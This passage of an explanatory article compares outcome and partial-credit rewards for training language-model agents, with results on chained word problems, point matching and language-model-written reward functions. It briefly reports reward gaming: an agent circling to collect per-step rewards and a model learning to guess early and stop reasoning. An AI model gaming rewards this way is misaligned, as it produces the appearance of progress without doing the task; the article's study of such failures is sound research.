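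The gap also narrows as steps become more reliable. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 24-step chain succeeds 79% of the time, so an outcome reward already provides plenty of signal.

Errors are also not independent in practice. Motwani and colleagues chained school-level word problems so that each answer fed into the next question. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of pairs, but it solved only 35.1%. The team attributes the difference to skills that only chains require, such as tracking intermediate values.

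### Credit for reaching known points

Progressive point matching rewards an agent for reaching points in a reference solution, such as the intermediate quantities in a calculation. Each segment of a rollout earns a reward equal to the number of new points it reaches. Reaching a later point also earns credit for the points that lead up to it, so a correct answer earns the full score whatever route the agent took.

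A policy that always succeeds is therefore optimal. Zhu and colleagues make the same claim for their travel rewards, since every query has a feasible plan. As with routes A and B, this doesn't guarantee the correct ranking of policies that sometimes fail, and the travel agents still failed more than 40% of the time at the end of training.

Fu and colleagues tested their method on synthetic mathematics problems that required 8, 16 or 24 steps. A Gemini model judged which points a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had reached.

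| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Correct final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points reached, shared by the whole rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, credited by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

The results follow the theory fairly closely. On short problems the outcome reward did about as well as partial credit, and on the longest problems only segment-level credit produced a clear gain. The third row shows that a dense reward also has to measure progress toward the answer, because a segment can be logically sound and still make no progress.

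The gains were smaller on real mathematics problems. A model trained with point matching solved 45.9% of held-out problems, compared with 44.1% for GRPO, but it scored lower than GRPO on the AIME 2025 competition (53.5% compared with 56.0%). Point matching helped on problems that the original model had failed in all 16 test attempts, where an outcome reward has almost nothing to reinforce.

Those hard problems also produced an unexpected distortion. A model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt did better than one trained with 8,000 when both could use 16,000 in the test. The 8,000-token model had learned to guess an answer early and stop reasoning. Fu and colleagues suggest that it was under pressure to finish within its limit, while the 4,000-token model could never finish and earned credit only for intermediate points. Even a well-designed partial reward can therefore teach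 different habits depending on how long each attempt is allowed to be.

### When a language model writes the reward

Wang and colleagues examined the reward functions that a language model wrote for their grid puzzles and found two recurring faults. In the first, which they call reward flooding, small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function for the key-and-door puzzle gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps added up to a full point. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. In the second, the function got details of the environment wrong, such as the number for an action. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

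Results varied widely depending on which function the language model wrote. The first functions it wrote for the key-and-door puzzle led to an average success rate of 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. In a separate analysis, differences between the functions accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation, with an interval of 66% to 100%.

The team then gave the language model different kinds of feedback for revising its rewards, with ten training seeds each.

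| Feedback for the revision | Key-and-door puzzle | Corridor puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus automatic warnings about the current reward | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list of faults accounts for much of the improvement, and the further gain from the warnings could be due to chance. In a stricter comparison, the first attempt was made with the same list and a full description of the environment, and revising that attempt brought no statistically reliable gain across two puzzles and three language models.

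One warning that is easy to apply elsewhere appears when the average reward exceeds 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeed. It can be wrong, since an agent may collect milestones before it learns to finish, and removing the warning seemed to help in one small test. All these experiments trained small networks on puzzles or simulated robots, so they show how written rewards can fail but not how often they fail for language-model agents.

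### Easier tasks and fading credit

Larger groups, easier tasks and temporary partial credit all address the shortage of successes while leaving the final objective binary.

| Approach | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger groups | At least occasional successes | The number of rollouts grows roughly as 1/p, where p is the success rate |
| Easier tasks first | Related tasks at several levels of difficulty | Skills may not carry over to the hard tasks |
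| Partial credit that fades out | A useful partial score early in training | The agent may not unlearn what the score taught it |

The chained word problems provide direct evidence for starting with easier tasks. Motwani and colleagues rewarded only the final answer and lengthened the chains from one problem to five during training. Success rose from 6.7% to 18.8% on four-problem chains and from 3.6% to 9.8% on five-problem chains. Spending the same amount of computation only on five-problem chains left these rates below where they started, at 3.2% and 1.5%. Training on a random mixture of lengths lowered them further, to 0.5% and 0%, so the order mattered as well as the presence of easy problems. According to the theory, dense rewards would help about as much, but the main experiments don't include them.

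Easier tasks can matter even when the reward includes partial credit. Wu and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model with the staged reward on 1,000 queries of different difficulty. It reached 49.9% with a mixture of difficulties, 45.3% with easy queries only, and 25.9% with hard queries only. In the hard-only run, the dense stage at the start of training did not make up for the lack of tasks the model could complete.

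The evidence for fading out partial credit is weaker. The staged reward did best for the two smaller travel models and worst for the largest, though these appear to be single runs. Zhu and colleagues found no significant benefit with five seeds. In the programming experiments on pass rates, switching to the all-tests-pass reward avoided a loss but brought no other improvement. Wu and colleagues' schedule used the binary reward only for the last fifth of training, which left little time to correct bad behavior learned earlier.

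Companies that have published their methods use both partial-credit and binary rewards. LinkedIn's researchers used dense rewards for their longest Planner-R1 runs, and the Qwen-CUA report describes partial credit for some computer-use tasks. Pu and colleagues, who plan to release their code through Alibaba's research repository, chose a binary reward for AppWorld and ran more rollouts instead.
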